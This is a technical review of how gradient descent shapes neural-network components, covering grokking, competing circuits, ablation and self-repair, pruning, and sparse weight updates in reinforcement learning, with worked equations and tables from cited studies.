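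In the shrinking-data experiment, the generalising circuit faded although it still answered every training example correctly. Neither circuit was displaced because it made mistakes in training. Whether the generalising circuit survived depended on how large the memorising circuit's weights had to be, which in turn depended on the amount of training data. The outcome therefore couldn't have been predicted by inspecting the generalising circuit alone.

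Grokking also occurs without weight decay, although it usually takes longer. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. They also expect changes to be less sudden in language models, where many circuits contribute to each prediction and differ widely in speed and efficiency.

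### Competition between frequencies

Modular addition allows many rival solutions instead of two. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained networks to add modulo p, usually with p = 59. Such networks learn to place the numbers around circles, much like the hours on a clock. A circle with frequency k puts the number t at the point

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

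If p were 5, frequency 1 would arrange the numbers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and frequency 2 in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. With p = 59 there are 29 different circles. All are faintly present in the random starting embeddings, but only three to five usually survive training.

Circles that started out stronger were more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues reused the same starting embeddings in many runs with different random weights elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a circle's initial strength and how often it survived. When they changed the initial strength of single circles by hand, those far above the average almost always survived and those far below it rarely did, so initial strength is at least partly a cause of survival.

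Circles were also more likely to survive if they shrank more slowly in the first few steps, when weight decay made all of them shrink. A simple classifier that used initial strength and the rate of early shrinkage separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. Unless the test used equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, this is little or no better than predicting that no circle survives, which is right 83% to 90% of the time if three to five of the 29 circles survive.

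The circles also affected each other. Ding and colleagues described their strengths x with a set of linear equations:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

A positive αᵢⱼ means circle i grows faster when circle j is strong, and a negative one means it grows more slowly. The equations matched the first 1,000 steps of training well, even in a version that set most of the coefficients to zero. Some pairs of circles seemed to compete and others to cooperate. But a close fit is weaker evidence of this than an intervention would be, because two circles can grow at the same time without either helping the other.

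Ablations gave clearer evidence of cooperation among the circles. A trained network could no longer add with only one circle left. Its loss was still high with two circles and close to zero with three. So the importance of any one circle depended on which others remained, as with the two neurons in the XOR network.

Competition depended on weight decay, as the efficiency account suggests. Without it, every circle survived and the network failed to generalise. Larger embeddings also let more circles survive.

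A strong start improves a circle's chances of surviving, but one of the experiments counts against the idea that training only chooses among structures already present. Ding and colleagues found the circle that ended up strongest in an ordinary run, then restarted training with every other circle set to zero in the embeddings. The network brought some of the missing circles back and finished with four.

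### Strategies that share parts

All these accounts of competition treat the competing parts as separate. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied two strategies that share some attention heads. They trained a transformer with two attention layers to label handwritten characters. Each input showed two labelled characters, then a third to label, which was always of the same kind as one of the first two.

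The network could solve this with an in-context strategy, finding the matching character in the input and copying its label. It could also use a memory strategy, learning during training which label belongs to each kind of character and then looking for that label in the input. Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels to check whether the network followed the input or its training. The in-context strategy appeared first and dominated for a while, but the memory strategy later replaced it.

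The second-layer heads did mostly the same work before and after the network switched strategies. They find a label and copy it to the output, which both strategies need. But in the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own token instead. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the network's behaviour hardly changed, except in the very earliest versions. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the switch stopped.

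Learning one strategy could also help the network learn the other. On data that only the in-context strategy could solve, a network trained from scratch got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training with the memory strategy. Yet when training continued on the original data, a fully developed memory strategy prevented the in-context one from appearing. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

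They also built a mathematical model of the process. With single numbers in place of their vectors, and a correct value of 1 for each, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

Here a belongs only to the in-context strategy and d only to the memory strategy, while b and c belong to both. Singh and colleagues set μ and α to 0.1. The in-context strategy alone (a = b = c = 1, d = 0) brings the loss down to 0.1, and the memory strategy alone (b = c = d = 1, a = 0) brings it to zero. In their full model, d is a longer vector than a and takes longer to learn, so the model learns the in-context strategy first, which sets b and c to useful values. As d then grows close to 1, the first term becomes almost zero whatever the value of a, and the last term pushes a back to zero while b and c stay where they are.

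If the in-context circuit were a unit of selection, all its parts should have faded together, but only the first-layer parts did. The shared heads survived because another strategy depended on them, so two circuits that share parts can't both be separate units of selection.

The data also affected which strategy lasted. The in-context strategy no longer faded when the matching character in the input was the same image as the one to label. This change also prevented fading in a 12-layer transformer.

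### Algorithms that outlive their components

A language model can keep performing the same computation during training while the attention heads that carry out its steps change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The models solve it in three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and a third group raises the probability of the remaining name.

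In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy names to the output after about 4 billion tokens. It stopped abruptly at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. The main head for continuing sequences such as the days of the week lost that role late in training, while a head in another layer gained it. Performance on the tasks remained steady, and Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one, may have helped.

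To check whether the algorithm had changed, they measured how much each of the three steps still relied on the expected kind of head. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these measures generally stayed above 50% and did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. The division of labour lasted even though the particular weights carrying it out did not.

The algorithm is an awkward unit of selection because gradient descent changes weights, and a researcher can ablate an algorithm only by ablating the heads that currently carry it out. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, which might be less stable.

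In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of turnover down to single neurons. They studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet", using a model with one billion parameters and ten training runs of a model with 410 million. The models learned the rule within the first 2% of training, but the circuit behind it kept changing. In the billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 carried the information at first, but by step 18,000 of 143,000 a head in layer 13 was the most important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

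The neurons were more stable than the heads. At step 18,000, 21 neurons at the subject of the sentence accounted for at least half of the effect, and 18 of them were still in the equivalent group at the end of training. As the layer-13 head took over, most of the important neurons began to send their signals through it or read from it instead of the old head. Training therefore kept many of the circuit's neurons but changed the connection between them.

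The circuits also tended to shrink over training, although not steadily. In the billion-parameter model, the group that accounted for half of the effect had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, this group grew sharply when the training loss spiked. By the end of training, a circuit of 18 neurons and one head carried most of the information in the billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues don't know why circuits shrink, but they suggest that the early, spread-out circuit acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

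Another recent test casts doubt on whether each task has a single circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. It measured reuse, the extent to which the circuits for different examples of the same task share components. Reuse was 44–67% in the first 32 billion tokens, depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and stayed at or below 26% on every task for the rest of the main training run. By the study's main criterion, the final checkpoint of that run no longer had a shared circuit for one logic task.

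This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding, but they studied a single grammatical rule, neuron by neuron. A broader task may use different components for different examples even if each rule within it has a compact circuit. The shared components also didn't always matter more than random ones. On a multiple-choice task about colours, after a final stage of training on selected data, ablating the larger version of the shared circuit cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while ablating an equally large random set cut it to 38–63%. With the smaller version of the circuit, ablating a random set of the same size reduced accuracy just as much.

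## What pruning, ablation and weight changes can show

Much of the evidence for the four views comes from removing parts of a trained network or from comparing its weights before and after a stage of training. Either method can mislead researchers about which part training acted on.

### The case against single ablations

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, set out the main objection to ablation. The rest of the network has learned to work with the neuron that a researcher switches off, so the damage measures how much the finished network relies on that neuron, not whether training needed or favoured it. Also, if several neurons do the same job, switching off one does little harm, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the job doesn't matter.

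Suppose three attention heads add 4, 2 and 2 to the score of the correct answer, and the network answers correctly whenever the total exceeds 3. Either the strongest head alone or the other two together would be enough. Removing any one head leaves a total of at least 4, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, even though the gradient strengthened all three early in training, when the total was still too low.

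The objection grew out of earlier work on image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, gave the full results behind the neuron-deletion experiments described earlier. They switched off more and more neurons in random order. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true ones. They also compared the damage from removing each neuron with its selectivity:

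selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average output for all the other classes. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 on handwritten digits and −0.428 on small photographs.

These correlations could mean that selective neurons are unimportant, or that other neurons hold the same information. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which selectivity seemed unimportant when researchers removed single neurons but useful when they removed many together, which suggests duplication. Morcos and colleagues describe how dropout could produce this duplication. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, and a network can withstand this by storing the same information in several places. When they trained networks with dropout on shuffled labels, accuracy held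 up until the share of ablated neurons passed the share that dropout had switched off, and then fell quickly.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by intervening during training. They added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded the average selectivity of the neurons. In one image classifier, lowering selectivity raised test accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about two points. Raising selectivity made every network less accurate. Ordinary training therefore makes neurons more selective than the network needs, which shows that a property can emerge from training without being necessary. But the extra term acts on all the neurons at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether training treats each neuron as a unit.

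### Redundant induction heads

Attention heads can mask each other's importance in the same way. Before their work on competing strategies, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024, *What needs to go right for an induction head?*) trained a two-layer transformer on a simpler version of the same character-labelling task. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising them did not help.

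The trained network was 99.99% accurate, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved at least partly like induction heads. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. With the other seven switched off, the strongest head still reached 98%. The first layer was also redundant, with three heads that copied information from the previous token and that the induction heads used in overlapping combinations. The network therefore had several interchangeable routes through its two layers instead of a single induction circuit.

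Singh and colleagues then trained the network again for each second-layer head, with only that head active in that layer from the start. Every head learned the task alone, though more slowly than the full network. The strongest head in the full network was also the fastest learner alone. But the second-strongest head was the third slowest alone, perhaps because the strongest head had helped it in the full network. So how a head develops alone only partly predicts how it will develop alongside others.

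Language models show similar redundancy on a larger scale. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) gave models 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The induction gain is how much lower the loss is on the copy. In each of six models, Wang took the five heads that behaved most like induction heads and replaced each head's output with its average. Wang also identified a larger group of heads around these five from the weights alone, by measuring how closely each head's output lines up with the inputs of later heads. The table shows the share of the induction gain that each ablation removed.

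| Model | Five induction heads | Group without those five | Whole group | Same number of random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |

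(Above 100%, the copy has become harder to predict than the original tokens.)

Removing the five heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. Wang discounts the highest figure, from GPT-Neo, because removing random heads from that model is also very damaging. The next highest is 60.8%, in GPT-2. The two lowest figures come from the larger GPT-2 models, where five heads are a smaller share of the total. Model size can't fully explain the differences, though, because removing five of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B destroyed 41.3% of the gain.

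The effects of removing heads aren't additive either. In GPT-2, removing the main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 other heads in the group that weren't induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. A head's importance therefore depends on which others the researcher removes with it. The whole group passes the removal test better than any single head, but it is a broad unit. It contains 30 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 and 443 of the 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B, and removing it also makes the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

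Wang's weight measurements can also track connections as they form. By step 1,000 of training in Pythia-160m, between 61% and 73% of head pairs lined up more closely than chance in the connections that determine where heads attend. Pairs that lined up less closely than chance became common only later. These measurements show when the connections formed, but not whether training strengthened them one at a time or as a group.

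### How self-repair biases the estimates

Redundant heads work in parallel whether or not anyone removes one of them. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the network change what they do after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it with a head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head's output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If nothing later in the network reacts, removing the head changes the score by exactly the loss of its direct effect. Any difference is self-repair:

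self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the ablation measures less than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several families of language models and ran the models on ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

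Part of the cause is simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head in the last layer usually makes the stream smaller, so the factor falls to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, then

new score = (S / S′) × (old score − direct effect)

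Suppose the old score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S / S′ is 1.02. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. The rescaling involves no backup component, so self-repair alone isn't evidence that training prepared the network for the loss of a head.

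Another cause is cancellation. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Attention heads that perform copy suppression can have the same effect. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

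Whether an ablation is a good guide to training depends on why its result differs from the direct effect. If the cancelling neuron responds in proportion to the head, a small increase in the head's output raises the score by only 0.3 times that increase. The gradient on the head includes the same factor of 0.3, so the ablation is a better guide to training than the direct effect. A backup head that stays inactive until the main head is removed doesn't weaken the gradient on the main head, but it makes the main head look unimportant in an ablation.

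Self-repair also varies between heads, so it can change their ranking. Rushing and Nanda think this is tolerable in most circuit studies because a few components matter far more than the rest, but researchers may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones. They also report anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to have self-repair. This is compatible with Wang's results, since when one of several parallel heads is ablated, the others can compensate without changing their output.

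The result also depends on what replaces the missing output. Wang replaced outputs with their averages because setting an output to zero also removes a constant that later layers rely on, which can exaggerate a head's importance. In Morcos and colleagues' image classifiers, however, averages did more damage than zeros. Zeroing one head that Rushing and Nanda studied sometimes raised the correct token's score purely because of the rescaling, even though the head had been helping.

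### Pruning weights and pruning neurons

Engineers can prune single weights, as in the lottery ticket experiments, or whole neurons, heads or layers. Networks usually tolerate losing a larger share of their weights than of their neurons. This doesn't show that the parameter is the unit of selection, because networks should tolerate finer pruning better whatever unit training acted on. Removing a neuron is the same as removing all the weights attached to it, so an ideal method for pruning weights could match any result from pruning neurons, and would usually do better because it has more choices.

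In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) used pruning to compare sparsity in weights and in neurons. Kumar trained networks with a single hidden layer to tell two handwritten digits apart. Removing the 95% of weights closest to zero barely changed their performance. Networks with 12, 16 and 24 hidden neurons had no dead neurons before or after pruning. Kumar concludes that the networks are sparse in their weights but not in their neurons.

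This is a weak test, because each neuron starts with 784 incoming weights. Removing 95% of them leaves an average of about 39 per neuron, so a neuron would lose all its inputs only if the pruning were extremely uneven. Counting dead neurons also misses neurons that still respond to images but can no longer affect the answer because they have lost their only outgoing weight.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed whole neurons from the feedforward layers of four language models, two specialised in maths and two in code. They gave each neuron a score:

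score = (average activity on the model's own task − average activity on other text) / standard deviation

The other text consisted of questions about short passages and everyday conversations. The researchers then removed the neurons with the lowest scores, taking the same share from every layer. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Neurons removed | Maths, 7 billion parameters | Maths, 1.5 billion | Code, 7 billion | Code, 1.5 billion |
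|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 15% | 89.2 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 38.4 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

Siam and colleagues place a threshold at 15–20% of neurons removed, beyond which accuracy falls faster and the models more often get stuck repeating themselves. The smaller code model doesn't fit this pattern, because it lost about a quarter of its score when only 5% of its neurons were removed.

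Removing the same number of neurons at random did more damage at every level in all four models, so the neurons weren't interchangeable. Siam and colleagues also did the reverse and removed the neurons with the highest scores. The models came close to failure with 5% removed and couldn't do their own task at all with about 10% removed, while their answers on the other text changed relatively little.

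These results are good evidence that some neurons matter much more than others for a given task, but they are less informative about the unit of selection. Siam and colleagues removed neurons in large groups, which may have contained whole circuits, and they didn't prune individual weights for comparison. The score is also imperfect, since a neuron that is very active on both kinds of text can score lower than one that is barely active on either. Further training also recovered much of the loss, raising the larger code model from 43.3% to 68.3% with 35% of its neurons removed, so the remaining parts could do much of what the missing neurons had done.

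### Which weights change in reinforcement learning

Comparing a model's weights before and after training avoids the problem of redundancy, because the changes come from training itself. The clearest pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where a language model produces answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to reproduce answers from a dataset.

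Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5–30% of the parameters, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85% or more. The parameters changed by reinforcement learning were spread across almost every weight matrix, with the normalisation layers as the main exception.

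They then returned to the original model and trained only the parameters that had changed, freezing the rest. In two tests with different algorithms, this model matched or beat the fully trained one on every task, and 94.0% and 90.5% of its weights had the same values as the fully trained model's. This goes further than a lottery ticket, which only has to match the full network's accuracy. It looks like good evidence that training selects a subnetwork, unless the frozen parameters would hardly have moved anyway. In that case, freezing them should make little difference, whether or not the trained parameters form a unit.

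How many parameters fine-tuning changes seems to depend more on the data than on the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the parameters unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left only 7–8% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. If a model already gives an answer a high probability, it needs little adjustment to make that answer more likely.

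#### How number precision hides small changes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that the way computers store numbers exaggerates the pattern. Most of these models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has larger gaps between large numbers than between small ones. The next number above 1 is about 1.008, so an update that would raise a weight from 1 to 1.003 leaves the stored value at 1.

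The share of weights that training appears to change also depends on how changes are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight near 0.001, the next value that can be stored is only about 0.000008 away, so their method could miss a real change. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. They found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–19%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but in some models it changed most of them.

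When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, making more of the small updates large enough to store, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Many of the "unchanged" weights had therefore been receiving updates too small to be stored.

Precision doesn't explain everything, because the visible changes appeared in similar places across runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrix. Each of these rows and columns belongs to one of the numbers an attention head uses internally, so the visible changes cluster in groups larger than a single parameter. However,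 small weights changed more often than chance would predict, so the number format may account for part of the clustering.

Training also tended not to change the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, and it left those directions almost unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to these directions, the model learned slowly. When they trained only the other half plus the small weights, about 70% of the total, the model's progress closely followed the full run.

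To find out where the pattern comes from, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the attention heads' internal numbers in two layers of a model, which changed the weights but not what the model computed. They then trained the model and compared the parameters that changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the structure of the original weights causes the pattern. But a rotation spreads each direction over different parameters, so the overlap could fall even if training changed the same directions in both models. Either way, training can change different sets of parameters in two models that compute the same function, so the set of changed parameters is a poor candidate for a unit of selection.

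#### Same weights, different changes

Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that had learned maths by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. In nearly every layer, the two sets of changes were almost orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found. If one run changes two weights by +1 and +1 and another changes them by +1 and −1, the changes are orthogonal even though both runs changed the same weights.

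Wu and colleagues also merged pairs of models by combining their weight changes. Merging two models trained by reinforcement learning gave lower accuracy on school maths problems than the average of the two, while merging two supervised models raised accuracy. They infer that separate runs strengthen different circuits for the same task. They may be right, but they didn't identify the circuits, and in a network with billions of weights, two sets of mostly random changes would also be nearly orthogonal.

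Wu and colleagues count unchanged weights using the same fixed tolerance as Mukherjee and colleagues, and this choice makes a large difference. For DeepCoder, Wu and colleagues report that 70.3% of the weights did not change, while Zhu and colleagues' stricter count gives 45.5%. The shares of unchanged weights under supervised training and reinforcement learning also overlap more in Wu and colleagues' sample, where one supervised model kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one model trained by reinforcement learning kept only 46.5%.

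### An experiment that could separate the four views

A better test would disturb one part of a network during training and then track how the weights around it change. Singh and colleagues have built most of the tools for this. Their method, clamping, holds some of the network's internal values fixed from the start of training while the rest of the network trains. They used it to divide the induction circuit into three parts. One copies information from the previous token, another finds the matching character, and the third copies that character's label to the output.

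In ordinary training, the loss stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. When Singh and colleagues supplied the other two parts in finished form, the matching part and the label-copying part each learned quickly and smoothly. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, each with a correct value of 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²,  ∂L/∂a = −(1 − abc)bc

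If all three start at 0.1, the gradient on a has a size of about 0.01. With b and c clamped at 1, its size is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each of the three therefore learns slowly while the other two are small.

The parts can still be slowed separately. Training on more kinds of characters slowed the matching part but not the label-copying part, while adding more labels slowed only the label-copying part. Clamping also gives a part more help than it would normally get, and it doesn't show what happens to the rest of a circuit when one part gets weaker, which is what the four views disagree about.

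To test this, a researcher could train a small transformer until its components are partly formed, then make several identical copies. The researcher would leave one copy unchanged, weaken one part of each of the others, and resume training them all on the same data in the same order. The researcher could then compare the weights of each weakened copy with those of the unchanged one.

| View | Part to weaken | What should move with it |
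|---|---|---|
| Parameter | One weight | No particular group of other weights |
| Neuron | A neuron's outgoing weights | Its incoming weights, but not other neurons with related jobs |
| Direction | One direction in a head's query matrix | The matching direction in the key matrix, however the head's internal numbers divide it up |
| Circuit | A previous-token head | The matching weights of the induction heads that use it |

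To test layers, the researcher could weaken a layer's entire output and check whether its heads and neurons decline or recover together. Recovery matters because gradient descent may rebuild a useful part after the disturbance. Weakening random sets of weights by the same amount would show how much change to expect from any disturbance of that size.

Redundancy would be the main difficulty. If other induction heads can take over, accuracy may hardly change, so the researcher should track the weights instead. Repeating the test with those heads switched off would show whether a circuit's parts depend on each other more when the network has no alternative. The optimiser could matter too, since AdamW might split up a group of weights that plain gradient descent would change together.

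The answer may also depend on when in training the disturbance occurs. In the Pythia models, many neurons in the grammar circuit kept their roles while the attention heads that connected them changed. The same disturbance might therefore spread through the whole circuit early in training but stay within a few neurons later.

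## Whether training removes components that send faulty signals

Gradient descent can lower a network's error without removing the component that caused it. In the two-neuron example, training weakened the faulty neuron but also strengthened the helpful one, and more than half of the fault remained when the loss reached zero. Five things can happen to a faulty component during training.

| Fate | What changes | Does the fault remain in the weights? |
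|---|---|---|
| Repair | The component's own weights, until its output helps | No |
| Silencing | The component's own weights, until it no longer affects the answer | Sometimes |
| Bypassing | Earlier components, which stop setting off the fault | Yes |
| Offsetting | Other components, which cancel the faulty output | Yes |
| No gradient | Little or nothing | Yes |

The loss alone often doesn't favour one of these over another. Suppose a language model gives probability p to repeating an earlier word, and the repeat is right in a share q of such cases. The average loss is

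L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

If z = log(p/(1 − p)) is the score behind that probability, then

dL/dz = p − q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the gradient with respect to z is 0.2, so gradient descent lowers z from 2.20 toward 0.85. Every component that adds directly to z receives the same gradient of 0.2, whether or not it caused the overconfidence. The loss falls by the same amount whether the component that copies the word adds 1.35 less or another component subtracts 1.35. Which happens depends on the current weights, weight decay, and the information that reaches each component.

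### Repair and silencing

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) report a clear case of repair in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of characters in which one character acted as a trigger. Each string had its own target character. Either the target or a fixed noise token followed each trigger, with equal probability, so the network had to identify the target from what followed earlier triggers.

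In a network first trained without noise, an attention layer attended to whatever followed the earlier triggers, including noise tokens. After further training on noisy strings, the layer kept its function but attended only to the targets.

The repair seems to have depended on the second feed-forward layer, which took over the task of predicting noise tokens. The network still had to predict these tokens because they made up half of the correct answers in training. When the researchers removed this layer from a network trained on noisy strings, the network gave the target a probability of about 0.98. They also prove, for a simplified model, that once the feed-forward layer has learned the noise, the next gradient step directs attention more toward targets than toward noise tokens.

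Training can easily silence a neuron in a small network. In the XOR example, h₃ went silent because its outgoing weight fell to zero. A ReLU neuron can also go silent when its incoming weight falls to zero. Suppose a neuron receives the input 1, has an incoming weight of 0.2 and an outgoing weight of −1, and the rest of the network contributes a fixed 0.5 toward a target of 1. The neuron's contribution of −0.2 is faulty. Under gradient flow, the incoming weight falls to zero, the ReLU switches off and the neuron's weights stop changing. The outgoing weight is still −0.98, because gradient flow keeps the difference between the two squared weights constant, so new data that activated the neuron could bring the fault back. Without the ReLU, training would have repaired the neuron by pushing the incoming weight below zero, which makes the contribution positive.

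In larger networks, it is hard to find a component that training suppressed because its output was wrong. The memorising circuits that faded in the grokking experiments had given the correct output for every training example, and gradient noise can eliminate useful neurons. So a component's fading is only weak evidence that it was faulty.

### A head that corrects other components

The best-studied case of offsetting is attention head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines this head. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the score of "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

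The head's weights show that this behaviour applies to most of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, if the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten whose scores fall most. For 95.7% of tokens, if the residual stream predicts only that token, the head attends to it more strongly than to any other. These tests use idealised inputs. In real text, about 80% of the cases where removing the head most harmed the model's predictions were copy suppression.

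To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped it down. They kept only its attention to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(ablated)

where D is the average distance between the altered model's predictions and the normal model's. In the ablated version, an average replaces the head's whole direct output. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does to the final scores, though not all of it.

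Head 10.7 is often faulty by the definition used here. In the earlier example about John, Mary and the drink, it lowers the score of the right answer, a name that has already appeared. Earlier researchers had noticed such "negative heads" in narrow tasks and could not explain why a trained model would contain them. On ordinary text, though, the head reduces the loss, and like h₂ in the XOR network, it is useful when combined with other components even though it is harmful alone.

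It isn't known why the model offsets the copying instead of repairing it. McDougall and colleagues suggest three explanations. The head may exist to reduce overconfidence, since its direct effect makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. It may instead have formed to correct crude copying that the model learned early in training. Or it may counter a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. This last explanation can't fully account for copy suppression, because a weaker form also occurs in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

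A head's position in the network may matter too. An early copying head can't respond to what later layers will add, so if copying is right more often than wrong, weakening that head would lose good predictions along with bad ones. A head in layer 10 receives nearly the whole prediction, so it can correct the copying selectively.

### What dropout changes

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Dropout* (2014) that ordinary training encourages neurons to depend on one another. The gradient changes each neuron to reduce the loss given what the other neurons are doing, so neurons may learn to correct one another's mistakes. The researchers called this co-adaptation and expected it to fail on new data, where the corrections might no longer match the mistakes. Dropout switches neurons off at random during training, so a neuron can't rely on any particular other neuron.

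The two-neuron example shows what this does to a fault. Suppose dropout switches off each neuron half the time and doubles the output of those that remain, which keeps the average output the same. If c₁ and c₂ are the two contributions, the average loss becomes

½(c₁ + c₂ − 1)² + ½(c₁² + c₂²)

The second term penalises large contributions that cancel. At the end of ordinary training, with contributions of 1.324 and −0.324, the first term is zero but the second is 0.929. Gradient flow on the average loss can stop only when both contributions equal ⅓, so dropout repairs the faulty neuron.

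The drawback is that the output is ⅔ instead of 1 when both neurons are on. This shortfall shrinks with more neurons, because n neurons would each contribute 1/(n + 1), giving an output of 0.99 for 100 neurons. Weight decay also removed the negative contribution in this example, but it left the useful contributions unequal. Dropout makes them equal because that makes the network least sensitive to the loss of any one neuron.

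Srivastava and colleagues compared autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, trained on handwritten digits with and without dropout. Many neurons trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes or spots, while single neurons trained without it had no recognisable pattern in their weights. The reconstruction error was similar. This fits the idea that dropout made the neurons less dependent on one another, but the evidence is a judgement from pictures of the weights. A neuron with a clear pattern may also still make mistakes that others correct.

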